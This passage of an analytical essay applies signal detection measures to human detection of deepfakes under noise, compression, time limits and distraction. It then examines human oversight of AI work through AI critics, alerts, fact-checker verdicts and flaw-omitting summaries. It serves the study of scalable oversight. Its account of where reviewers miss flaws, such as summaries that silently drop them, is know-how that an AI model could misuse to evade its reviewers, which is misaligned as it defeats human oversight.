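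Preparation made a larger difference to listeners than the telephone line did. In a pilot, 20 people judged 16 kHz recordings without hearing any examples first. They recognised 68% of the artificial voices and called 11% of the human ones artificial, which gives a d' of 1.7 and a c of +0.39. For the main experiment, Wester and colleagues added ten examples and the story about the bank. Those listeners did better over the telephone than the pilot group did with clear sound. The comparison is loose because the groups differed in more than the examples, but it suggests that knowing what the fakes sound like can make up for mediocre sound quality.

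The speech systems of 2015 were crude by later standards. In *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021) used genuine speech and speech from three newer systems, of low, medium and high quality. The 165 listeners whose answers they analysed heard each kind in four conditions: clean, over restaurant noise, through a mobile-phone codec at its lowest rate, and through a Zoom call on a connection that kept dropping data.

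In clean audio, listeners judged both the genuine voices and the best synthetic voice to be human about 80% of the time, and the low- and medium-quality synthetic voices about 20% of the time. Their d' was therefore about 1.7 for the poorer synthetic voices and 0 for the best one. Since they were already at chance with the best one, a bad phone line could not make them any worse at recognising it.

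Restaurant noise raised the share of poorer fakes that passed as human to about 45%, and the share of genuine voices to about 90%. These rounded figures give a d' of 1.4 and a c of about +0.6, whereas c was 0 in clean audio. Most of the extra misses therefore came from listeners becoming more willing to call any voice human. The Zoom call had the opposite effect. Listeners rated all voices, including genuine ones, as human less than half the time. Terblanche and colleagues suggest that the dropouts resemble the faults people expect in synthetic speech.

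Listeners in every age group gave the most correct answers in the Zoom condition. But three quarters of the samples were synthetic, so anything that made people call more voices synthetic raised their accuracy. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that lost data helps people spot fakes.

### Are listeners more suspicious or less able?

Two newer tests used good clones and clear sound. The 300 listeners in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) correctly identified 67.4% of real voices and 60.8% of clones, for a d' of 0.7. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues cloned the voices of four British and American newsreaders for *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) and had the clones repeat sentences the newsreaders had really spoken. Their 30 participants first heard a genuine sample of each voice, then recognised 63% of the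 clones and 70% of the genuine clips, for a d' of about 0.9. In both tests c was about +0.1, a slight bias towards answering "real".

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) report the opposite tendency in a much larger sample. They repeated an online game from *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), in which people hear a clip as often as they like, call it real or fake, and then learn the answer. About half the clips were real in both the original game and the repeat.

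| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Speech systems | 13 | 138 |
| Right on fakes | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Right on real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| d' | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong believe that people can hear the faults of synthetic speech as well as before but increasingly distrust authentic recordings, a change they call a "skepticism shift". The last two rows, which are derived from the accuracies, do not support the claim that people can hear the faults as well as before.

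A change of criterion moves the hit rate and the false alarm rate in the same direction, because a more suspicious listener flags more speech, both real and fake. A loss of sensitivity brings the two rates closer together. If players in 2026 had the same d' as in 2021 and rejected 35.9% of real speech only because they were more suspicious, they would have recognised about 80% of the fakes, but they recognised 71%. If they had lost sensitivity and kept a neutral criterion, they would have been right about 68% of the time on both real and fake speech. The result lies between these two cases, so players became somewhat more suspicious and also worse at telling real speech from fake.

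This conclusion does not depend on the standard model's assumption that the evidence follows bell curves, because a more suspicious listener who hears the same material must catch at least as many fakes as before, and these players caught slightly fewer. The simplest explanation is that the fakes improved while the listeners grew warier, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the hit rate. Players recognised 61.3% of the clips from commercial voice services and 75.4% of those from systems of an older design, such as Tacotron 2. At the 2026 false alarm rate, these hit rates give d' values of 0.65 and 1.05, respectively.

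The real clips are another possible cause. Müller and Choong drew them from three collections, including one of recordings found "in the wild", while the fakes in the earlier game came from a single 2019 research collection. If the newer recordings of real people sound rougher, listeners would reject more of them even if they were no more distrustful than before. Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would show whether listeners have become more distrustful.

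### Rare, brief, compressed and half-watched fakes

The most useful experiment on poor viewing conditions comes from Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*. They took silent 12-second clips of single faces and removed the fakes with glaring faults as well as those that nobody could tell from the original. In the baseline condition, participants judged 100 clips, half of them fake, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer. Four other groups did the same task with one change each:

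- Only 20% of the clips were fake.
- The clip vanished after two seconds.
- The software compressed the video heavily, at a rate factor of 40. (Values of 23 to 28 count as acceptable quality.)
- Nine digits flashed up on the video one after another, and participants had to count the odd ones.

Each group had about 180 people. The results below are for those who worked without the AI aid that the study also tested. Brackets show the change from baseline.

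| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.73 | 0.28 | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| Fakes rare (20%) | 0.55 (−0.18) | 0.16 (−0.12) | 1.19 (−0.10) | 0.48 (+0.49) |
| Two-second clips | 0.65 (−0.08) | 0.28 (0) | 1.04 (−0.25) | 0.11 (+0.12) |
| Counting digits | 0.67 (−0.06) | 0.31 (+0.03) | 1.03 (−0.26) | 0.03 (+0.04) |
| Heavy compression | 0.66 (−0.07) | 0.40 (+0.12) | 0.67 (about −0.5) | −0.08 (−0.07) |

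Josephs and colleagues print a sensitivity (d') of 4.57 for heavy compression, which is impossible with the hit and false alarm rates they report and duplicates an effect size from another of their tables. The corrected value, calculated from the average hit and false alarm rates, is 0.67. The same calculation gives 1.20 for the baseline, slightly less than the published average of individual scores, so compression removed a little under half of the viewers' sensitivity.

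Hit rates fell most when fakes were rare and by about the same amount in the other three conditions, but the false alarm rates show that the causes differed. When fakes were rare, false alarms also fell, and the small drop in d' was not statistically significant. Viewers could tell fakes from genuine clips about as well as before but demanded more evidence before they called a clip fake. Compression lowered the hit rate about as much as the two-second limit did, but it also made viewers call far more genuine clips fake. Compression and counting digits both lowered d' without a significant change in c. The two-second limit lowered d' and also made viewers demand more evidence, so the hit rate fell while the false alarm rate stayed the same.

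A warning could therefore help viewers catch the fakes they miss because fakes are rare, but on compressed video, where they already reject 40% of genuine clips, it would make them reject even more.

### Why people miss what is rare

The second row of the table shows what psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It is well known from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. When targets are rare, searchers miss a larger share of them.

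Part of this is reasonable. With one fake in five clips and a d' of 1.19, a viewer who wants to be right as often as possible should set c at ln(4)/1.19, or about 1.16. That viewer would be right 82% of the time but would catch only 29% of the fakes. The actual viewers moved less than halfway to that setting. They caught 55% of the fakes and were right about 78% of the time, slightly less often than someone who called every clip real. Their smaller shift is better for anyone who cares more about catching fakes than about avoiding false alarms.

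The viewers got feedback after every clip, so they could learn how rare the fakes were. Groh and colleagues also varied the share of fakes in one experiment, but their participants got no feedback and did the opposite, calling speeches fake less often when more of them were fake. The low-prevalence effect therefore seems to depend on people having some way to learn the base rate. Reviewers of AI work usually learn part of it, because most of the outputs that anyone follows up turn out to be sound.

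People's initial expectations also affect their judgements. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where visitors judged whether photographs were real. At first, visitors called 63% of the images fake, presumably because the site had invited them to look for fakes, but this tendency weakened after a few images.

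### Attention shared with another task

Gohsen and colleagues also tested divided attention, but their result differed from that of Josephs and colleagues. Their participants judged newsreaders' voices while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 66% with the digits and 68% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two results are compatible. Gohsen's participants saw the digits but judged the voices by ear, whereas in the other experiment the digits appeared on the video that people had to inspect. Gohsen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the digits used working memory while recognising clones needs another kind of attention. They also consider that the task may have been too easy, since 19 of the 30 participants found the voices no harder to judge with the digits. The sample was small, and the spread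 of the scores means the true loss could be as large as about seven points, more than the four to five lost in the video experiment.

In a further test, the same 30 people heard the newsreaders over ordinary news footage in which no speaker was visible. The footage contained no evidence about the voice, yet accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help people concentrate. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, because this test always came last. The test also used different clips, and only eight per person. Müller and Choong's players improved from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, though they had feedback.

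All of these participants knew they were there to judge recordings, so none was inattentive in the everyday sense. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) notes that listeners who are not paying attention perform close to chance, and argues that tests without the context of everyday communication overestimate how well people detect fake speech. A distracting task in a laboratory probably lowers accuracy less than real distraction does, because the participant still has to judge every clip.

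### How much compression a viewer can tolerate

The loss from compression grows unevenly. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) showed 143 people, mostly computer science students, still frames from videos, half of them real and half with a manipulated face. The d' column is calculated assuming no response bias, because the published figures give only overall accuracy.

| Compression | Accuracy | d' (no bias) |
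|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 1.17 |
| Light (setting 23) | 71% | 1.11 |
| Heavy (setting 40) | 61% | 0.56 |

Light compression discards much of a video's data, but it lowered these viewers' accuracy by one percentage point. Heavy compression halved their d'. Josephs and colleagues later found roughly the same loss at the same setting with moving pictures and other fakes. Bias toward one answer could not easily explain the drop on its own, because viewers with an unchanged d' would score 61% only if they were right on about 96% of one kind of image and 26% of the other. In an earlier test, reported in *FaceForensics* (2018), 14 viewers were right about 50% of the time on heavily compressed images.

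The fakes in these tests are old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, had 271 people rate silent five-second clips, some real and others from seven categories of fake. Each clip had a high-resolution and a low-resolution version. The raters' AUC was more than 8 points higher (on a scale of 100) for the high-resolution versions. Of the ten detection programs tested, one gained as much as the people did, two did worse on the sharper clips, and the average gain across all ten was 1.9 points.

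Two of the figures from that experiment overstate how well people detect fakes. Hasan and colleagues averaged about 17 ratings for each video before comparing videos, so the overall human AUC of 93 describes a small crowd, and a single viewer would score lower. The human d' of 7 is inflated by the way it was calculated. In most comparisons, the averaged ratings wrongly flagged no real videos. Because z(0) is minus infinity, the calculation must replace the zero with a small number, and a tiny one produces a very large d'. With the correction that Josephs and colleagues use for such cases, the same rates would give a d' of about 2.8.

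Josephs and colleagues also took the majority verdict on each video. The majority was right 84% of the time in the baseline condition, 82% on two-second clips and 80% when viewers were counting digits, so pooling verdicts recovered most of the accuracy that individual viewers had lost. On compressed video, the majority was right only 72% of the time. Adding reviewers helps much more when they miss different things, as distracted people do, than when the evidence is missing from the copy they all see.

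### What codecs throw away

A codec is a program that shrinks a recording for storage or transmission and rebuilds it afterwards. The H.264 codec, which many social networks use, predicts each small block of a picture from neighbouring blocks or earlier frames and stores only the difference between the prediction and the real block. It breaks this difference down into coarse and fine patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, and rounds the result to a whole number. Faint patterns round to zero and are lost. These are mostly fine patterns, whose loss viewers are least likely to notice. A numbered setting controls the step size, which doubles with every six points, so a setting of 40 is about seven times as coarse as a setting of 23.

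Many signs of a fake are in the fine detail that compression removes. A face-swapping program usually gets the large features right, because viewers would easily spot a misplaced eye. Its remaining mistakes tend to be small, such as a faint edge where the new face meets the old skin, a texture that is too smooth, or a slight flicker between frames. Forgers stop correcting their work at about the point where viewers would no longer notice the mistakes, which is also the level of detail that codecs are designed to discard. Rössler and colleagues write that compression and resizing are known for "laundering" the traces of manipulation.

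Compression also blurs skin in genuine video and leaves blocky edges that look like signs of tampering. This probably explains why the false alarm rate rose from 0.28 to 0.40 in Josephs and colleagues' experiment. Light compression does little harm because it mostly removes detail that people were not using.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* lists pitch, pauses, audible breaths and the small bursts of air in consonants such as "t" and "p" among the cues that people can hear. A telephone line preserves pitch and pauses but loses some of the breaths and bursts, which are brief and quiet and have much of their energy above 4 kHz. This partial loss fits the moderate fall in d' that Wester and colleagues measured. *RVCBench* (2026) confirms with acoustic measurements that compression and narrowband transmission remove detail from cloned speech.

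Wester and colleagues reduced the range of frequencies but did not use a codec, so a real call may be worse than their telephone condition. Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*, separated the two effects for programs that identify which system generated a fake voice. Codecs caused most of the loss in performance. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects for human listeners.

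The mobile-phone codec that Terblanche and colleagues used runs at 4,750 bits per second, about a fiftieth of what an uncompressed 16 kHz recording needs. That is too little data to carry the sound wave itself, so the phone sends settings for a simple model of the vocal tract, and the receiving phone rebuilds the voice from them. A genuine caller's voice therefore reaches the listener as partly synthetic speech. With this codec, listeners rated genuine voices as less human than synthetic voices from the best speech system.

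Compression can hardly worsen viewers' verdicts if they already can't tell real videos from fake ones. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), researchers recorded the answers, brain waves and eye movements of 24 people who watched real and fake videos, and none of the three measures reliably distinguished the two. If an experiment finds that compression does no harm, the first thing to check should be its baseline d', which measures how well viewers tell real from fake before compression.

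### One second, five seconds, twenty seconds

More viewing time should help if each further look brings new evidence. The formula for combining independent cues, used in the comparison of sound and picture, also applies here. If every second of viewing were an independent cue of equal strength, d' would grow with the square root of viewing time, so it would be 2.2 times as high after five seconds as after one.

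Kamali and colleagues tested the effect of viewing time. In the main phase, 37,568 people judged 149 real photographs and 450 AI-generated ones. The team had picked the AI-generated images from more than 3,000 because they were not obviously fake at first glance. After the first five images, the website showed each one for a randomly chosen length of time.

| Time on screen | Right on AI images | Right on real images | d' |
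|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 1.2 |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 1.5 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | 1.6 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | 1.65 |

People reached most of their final sensitivity within one second. The next four seconds raised d' by about a quarter, far less than the square-root rule predicts, and the fifteen after that added about a tenth. A still photograph does not change, so looking longer adds evidence only when the eye moves to a part it has not yet examined.

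Rössler and colleagues also compared viewing limits of 2, 4 and 6 seconds and found no significant difference between them. With about 2,900 answers for each limit, their test could have missed a gain of two percentage points, so it does not contradict the larger experiment.

In the baseline condition of the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, clips ran for 12 seconds and viewers were not rushed, but the median viewer answered after 2.8 seconds, even though each further second would have shown new frames. The two-second limit therefore shortened a typical viewer's watching time by less than a second, yet it still lowered d' by 0.25. A longer clip would not have helped viewers who stopped at 2.8 seconds unless something had made them keep watching.

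Accuracy also varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. With one second to look, people did worse than chance on 43% of the AI images, meaning that most people judged them wrongly after a glance. The share of such images fell to 30% at five seconds and 17% at twenty, and stayed at 17% with no time limit. Accuracy on one image rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty.

Extra viewing time also helped more with some kinds of flaw than with others. Kamali and colleagues labelled the faults in the harder images, those that fewer than 80% of people got right. Some faults were anatomical, such as an impossible hand, and some were stylistic, such as waxy skin. Others were functional, meaning that an object could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merged into a jacket. With one second to look, people were right on 55% of the images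 with functional faults, 59% of those with anatomical faults and 60% of those with stylistic faults. With unlimited time, accuracy improved by 18% for functional faults and by 11% for the other two.

Of the three, functional faults are most like a subtle flaw in a piece of work. To notice one, the viewer has to look away from the main subject, recognise the object and know how it should work. The researchers found functional faults in 59% of the images they labelled, more than any other kind, but participants mentioned one in only 21% of the comments explaining their verdicts, compared with 61% for anatomy.

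## Views altered to make flaws easier to see

Some processing makes a flaw easier to notice while keeping the evidence of it, for example by enlarging a faint flaw in a video or attaching a note to a suspicious line of code. Under the data-processing inequality, the altered view adds no information, but it can still help a reviewer who would have overlooked the flaw.

### Exaggerating the faults in a fake face

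Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Caricatures*, describe a program that distorts fake faces until viewers can hardly miss the faults. It works in three steps:

1. People watched three-second clips from 1,800 fake videos and painted over whatever looked unnatural. The researchers merged these marks into a heat map for each frame.
2. A neural network learned to predict the heat maps. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the human maps, compared with 0.42 for a plain blob in the middle of the frame.
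3. The program compares each frame with the next, enlarges the difference where the heat map is strong, and rebuilds the video.

In outline, the third step is

new frame = current frame + α × A × (next frame − current frame)

where the frames are in the network's internal code, A is the heat map and α is a strength that the user sets. Where α × A is greater than 1, the movement is larger than in the original, so a slight flicker can become a ripple across the cheek. The human marks matter because a detector can rely on patterns that people cannot see, and enlarging those might not help a viewer.

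Josephs and colleagues tested these caricatures in the five viewing conditions described in the previous section. Separate groups did the same tasks, with a caricature in place of each fake.

| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | d' without caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.75 | 1.29 |
| Fakes rare (20%) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.85 | 1.19 |
| Two-second clips | 0.94 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 1.04 |
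| Counting digits | 0.93 | 0.08 | 3.06 | 1.03 |
| Heavy compression | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3.32 | 0.67 |

Poor viewing conditions hardly lowered the hit rate for viewers of the altered clips. Making fakes rare lowered it by almost nothing, compared with 18 percentage points for unaided viewers. With a d' of 3.85, the criterion that maximizes accuracy when one clip in five is fake is only 0.36, compared with 1.16 for unaided viewers, so a viewer can allow for the rarity of fakes and still catch nearly all of them.

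These figures measure how easily people see the distortion rather than how well they would do with a working detector, because the researchers distorted every fake and no genuine clip. The view therefore depended on the right answer as well as on the clip, so the data-processing inequality does not apply to it.

A real detector would distort some genuine clips and miss some fakes. When Fosco and colleagues trained their detector on one collection of videos and tested it on the collection Josephs and colleagues used, its AUC was 0.77, equivalent to a d' of about 1.0. At a neutral cut-off, it would distort about 70% of the fakes and 30% of the genuine clips. Viewers who flagged only the distorted clips would do slightly worse than the unaided viewers in the baseline condition. This comparison is rough because Josephs and colleagues had removed the easiest and hardest fakes, and because a detector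 trained on similar videos would do better.

The false alarm rate in the baseline condition fell from 28% to 3%, even though the genuine clips were the same. Viewers had apparently learned to wait for an obvious ripple before calling a clip fake. Josephs and colleagues warn that people who get used to caricatures may stop noticing subtle faults in undistorted fakes.

### The same verdict as a picture or as text

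In a small test with 30 people per group, Fosco and colleagues found that viewers caught 53% of difficult fakes without help, 78% when a text flag marked them and 94% when they saw caricatures. Caricatures improved detection over unmarked fakes by 14 percentage points after 0.3 seconds of viewing and by 43 points after five seconds.

Josephs and colleagues compared the two kinds of alert again in their Study 2, with 298 people. Participants rated on a slider how sure they were that a clip was fake, then saw "the model's guess" and could change their rating. One group saw the guess as a sentence saying that the model estimated the video to be real or fake. The other group saw the clip again, as a caricature if it was fake. The groups did equally well on easy fakes, but the caricature group ended up more accurate and more confident on medium and difficult ones. Caricatures led people to revise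 their ratings more often, though not by larger amounts.

The researchers took the guess from the known answers, so it was always correct. The text therefore contained the answer, and the caricature could only make people more willing to accept it. Even so, the caricature group identified only 64% of fakes. Participants in the first study had caught about 95%, probably because they got feedback after each clip and could learn what the ripples meant.

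Study 2 does not show what happens when the aid is wrong, but a more convincing alert would presumably also make its mistakes more convincing. People may also ignore an imperfect aid when it is right. Josephs and colleagues cite an experiment by Boyd and colleagues in which people using a model with 90% accuracy reached 63% accuracy, and other research in which people cooperated less with a model after seeing it make errors. In Study 2, participants who were more confident at the start revised their ratings less often, and those who were less accurate at the start were no more likely to revise theirs.

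### Why a pointer differs from a label

A warning on every item ("this may contain errors") can only lower the reviewer's criterion (c). Labels on individual items provide evidence about which ones are flawed, but no more than the labeller had. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 1, half the items are flawed, and a program correctly labels 80% of the flawed items and 80% of the sound ones. If the program's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, the reviewer is most accurate with c at −1.39 for items labelled flawed and +1.39 for items labelled sound.

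| Item | Flagged without labels | Flagged with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, labelled flawed | 69% | 97% |
| Flawed, labelled sound | 69% | 19% |
| Sound, labelled flawed | 31% | 81% |
| Sound, labelled sound | 31% | 3% |

The reviewer's accuracy rises from 69% to 81%, but following the label alone would have given 80%. Among items with the same label, the reviewer's d' is still 1. The label has only moved the criterion, down for some items and up for others. Using the label sensibly makes the reviewer miss most of the flaws that the program missed.

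A pointer shows the reviewer where to look. In the invoice example from the first section, it could be a link to the line in the log where the script skipped the foreign invoices. A manager who reads that line has evidence missing from the half-page summary, so d' rises for that item. If the link leads to a harmless line, the manager can see that nothing is wrong there and loses a minute. The pointer helps only if the manager understands the line. It also implies that something may be wrong, so it can lower the criterion.

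Labels can also change what a reviewer looks for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, some participants adjusted their priorities when they saw that an AI had written the code. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less expected more logical errors. The label gave neither group any evidence about the particular code they were reviewing.

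### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Its example is a maze. If an AI says only that a path to the exit exists, the user has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also highlights the path, the user can trace it and see at once whether it crosses a wall. Even an AI that is less accurate than the user can then be useful, since the user can discard its mistakes and save effort on the rest.

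Most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld review show which words or figures influenced the AI. This can reveal how the AI reached an answer without showing whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research and check whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons with checkable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answer and confidence worked as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable when the results were already known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

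They also note that some answers are easier to verify than others. A highlighted path proves that a maze has a solution, but a failed path does not prove that it has none. Similarly, a critic that claims to have found a flaw can quote the faulty line, but there is usually no such short proof that the work is sound. A reviewer can therefore check a critic's complaints with little effort but learns little when the critic reports no flaws.

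### Written critiques of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out faults in summaries. Reviewers read a summary of one aspect of a text and listed the summary's faults, either unaided or with up to eight suggestions from a model. The researchers had some writers put a hard-to-detect fault in their summaries so that there would be known flaws to find.

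| | Alone | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Reviewers wrote more criticisms, and about the same share were valid, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Most of the additional criticisms were minor, though some identified serious faults. Reviewers did not save any time. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise flawed answers without being able to explain what was wrong, in which case a model could correctly label an answer as flawed without showing the reviewer where the flaw was.

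*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI applied the method to computer code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew what the bugs were, they could easily tell which critiques had caught them. The researchers used their ratings to train the critic.

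In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They reported invented and trivial problems more often than unaided contractors but less often than CriticGPT. A second contractor preferred the aided reviews more than 60% of the time, though OpenAI reports that invented bugs sometimes led contractors into mistakes.

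McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems the critic listed. Longer lists included more real bugs but also more false ones. This setting works like the critic's own criterion for reporting a problem.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The difference overstates how much the critiques helped, because the critic had also selected the answers, and reading a complaint may make reviewers stricter.

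These tests used short answers with errors that a critic could point out in one place. OpenAI notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. A critic that quotes one line at a time is less suited to mistakes of that kind.

Critiques may themselves need checking. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests whether people can check an AI's critiques by criticising them. On university entrance questions in mathematics, a small AI model answered 46% correctly. People who criticised its answers reached 53% accuracy, and people who criticised the AI's critiques reached 56%. People who answered the questions themselves were less accurate than the AI, so criticising was easier for people than answering.

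### Reviewers look where the critic points

A list of suspected flaws draws reviewers' attention away from everything not on it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Developers worked without a supplied review, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that listed every planted issue, which they believed was also automatic.

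Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They mostly commented on the places it flagged, while developers working alone commented on widely varying places. They reported more minor issues than those working alone, but no more serious ones. ChatGPT's comments helped them detect the flaws it could find, which were mostly minor. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

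Giving reviewers the same pointers to flaws can also make their ratings more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Ratings of one paper prove little, but reviewers who follow the same critique may all miss the flaws it omits, and a majority vote would not correct that.

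Much of the other recent evidence concerns preferences or the number of problems found. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company generally preferred an AI review at the start to an assistant they could question when they wanted, though this depended on how well they knew the code. An AI review at the start is also the arrangement that steered attention in Tufano's experiment. *ExCritique* (2026) reports that people found more faulty AI explanations with an interactive visual tool than with a baseline tool, even in a short session. The higher count could mean that people were more willing to call an explanation faulty, rather than better at telling faulty explanations from sound ones.

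*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial with 50 students. Each student will complete and lock a first review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The researchers will count both the major issues found and the false ones added. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists similarly judge each criticism for correctness, significance and evidence, because two reviews with the same overall score can contain entirely different criticisms.

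### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made the most direct comparison of pointers and verdicts in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, compared with 75.1% for human raters working alone.

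The fact-checker also produced a confidence score, based on how often repeated runs gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people were. The researchers therefore tested how best to help people with those sentences by showing different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of about 72 raters each.

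Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other display produced a statistically significant gain. The reason became clear when the researchers separated the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct:

- With the quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.
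- With the quotations, reasoning and verdict together, accuracy reached about 85% where the AI was right but fell significantly below the unaided level where it was wrong.

If overall accuracy with the full display was close to the unaided 69.3%, those raters must have been right on only about 45% of the sentences that the AI got wrong. The labels in the example above produced the same pattern. The published unaided figures are slightly inconsistent, since 71.3% and 61.5% average to about 67%, not 69.3%, so the size of the gain from quotations is uncertain. Showing two opposing explanations side by side neither helped nor misled raters, possibly because the display was so long that they ignored it.

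Jain and colleagues then combined the two kinds of rater. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of people who saw quotations decided the rest. This combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the combined figures may be somewhat too high.

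In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help. Practised raters could probably find good sources themselves, so the quotations added little information, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them.

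## Text summaries that leave out the flaw

A summary can mislead a reviewer by distorting a detail or by leaving it out. A reviewer may notice a distorted detail because it looks odd or clashes with the next sentence, but an omitted detail gives them nothing to notice. The half-page summary in the invoice example could have hidden the skipped invoices even if every sentence in it was true. Omission is therefore the typical danger of a summary, and a simple model gives an idea of how much harm it does.

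### What an omission does to the hit rate

Suppose a reviewer who reads the full record has a hit rate of H and a false alarm rate of F. The reviewer now gets a summary instead, and a flaw survives into the summary with probability q. If the flaw survives, the reviewer flags the output with probability H, as before. If it does not, the summary reads like a summary of sound work, and the reviewer flags it only as often as sound work, with probability F. The hit rate becomes

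H′ = qH + (1 − q)F

while the false alarm rate stays at F. The table uses H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, which correspond to a d' of 2. The last column shows what unlimited time with the summary could achieve at the same false alarm rate. Extra time can at most raise H to 1, so the hit rate cannot exceed q + (1 − q)F.

| Flaws that survive (q) | Hit rate | d' | c | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
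| 100% | 0.84 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.16 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

If half the flaws survive in the summary, d' falls from 2 to 1. Even the ceiling of 0.58 overstates what the reviewer can detect, because 0.08 of it comes from flawed outputs the reviewer flags by luck. A reviewer who read the summary perfectly and never raised a false alarm would catch exactly half the flaws.

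The criterion also appears to rise, although the reviewer is as suspicious as before. An organisation that saw a c of 0.5 might conclude that its reviewers had become complacent and tell them to be stricter. That would be a mistake, because a reviewer who only became more suspicious would have to flag about 69% of all sound outputs to get back to a hit rate of 84%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer with the summary would catch 25 of the 50 flawed ones instead of 42, and raise the same number of false alarms. The share of approved outputs with a flaw would rise from 1% to 3%.

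The model rests on four assumptions:

- A summary that omits the flaw looks exactly like a summary of sound work.
- A surviving flaw is as easy to find in the summary as in the full record.
- The summary adds no faults or warnings of its own, so F does not change.
- Whether a flaw survives has nothing to do with how easily the reviewer would have spotted it.

The second is often too pessimistic, because a hurried reader may miss more in a long log than in its summary (see the first section). The fourth could be wrong in either direction. For example, a summariser that drops mainly small flaws does less harm than the formula implies, because the reviewer would have missed those flaws anyway.

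Once some flawed items look exactly like sound ones, the evidence for flawed items no longer follows a single bell curve, and the measured d' depends on where the reviewer puts the criterion. The AUC, which does not depend on the criterion, falls from A to q × A + (1 − q)/2, where q is the share of flawed items whose summaries still show the flaw. If q is 0.5, an AUC of 0.92 falls to 0.71.

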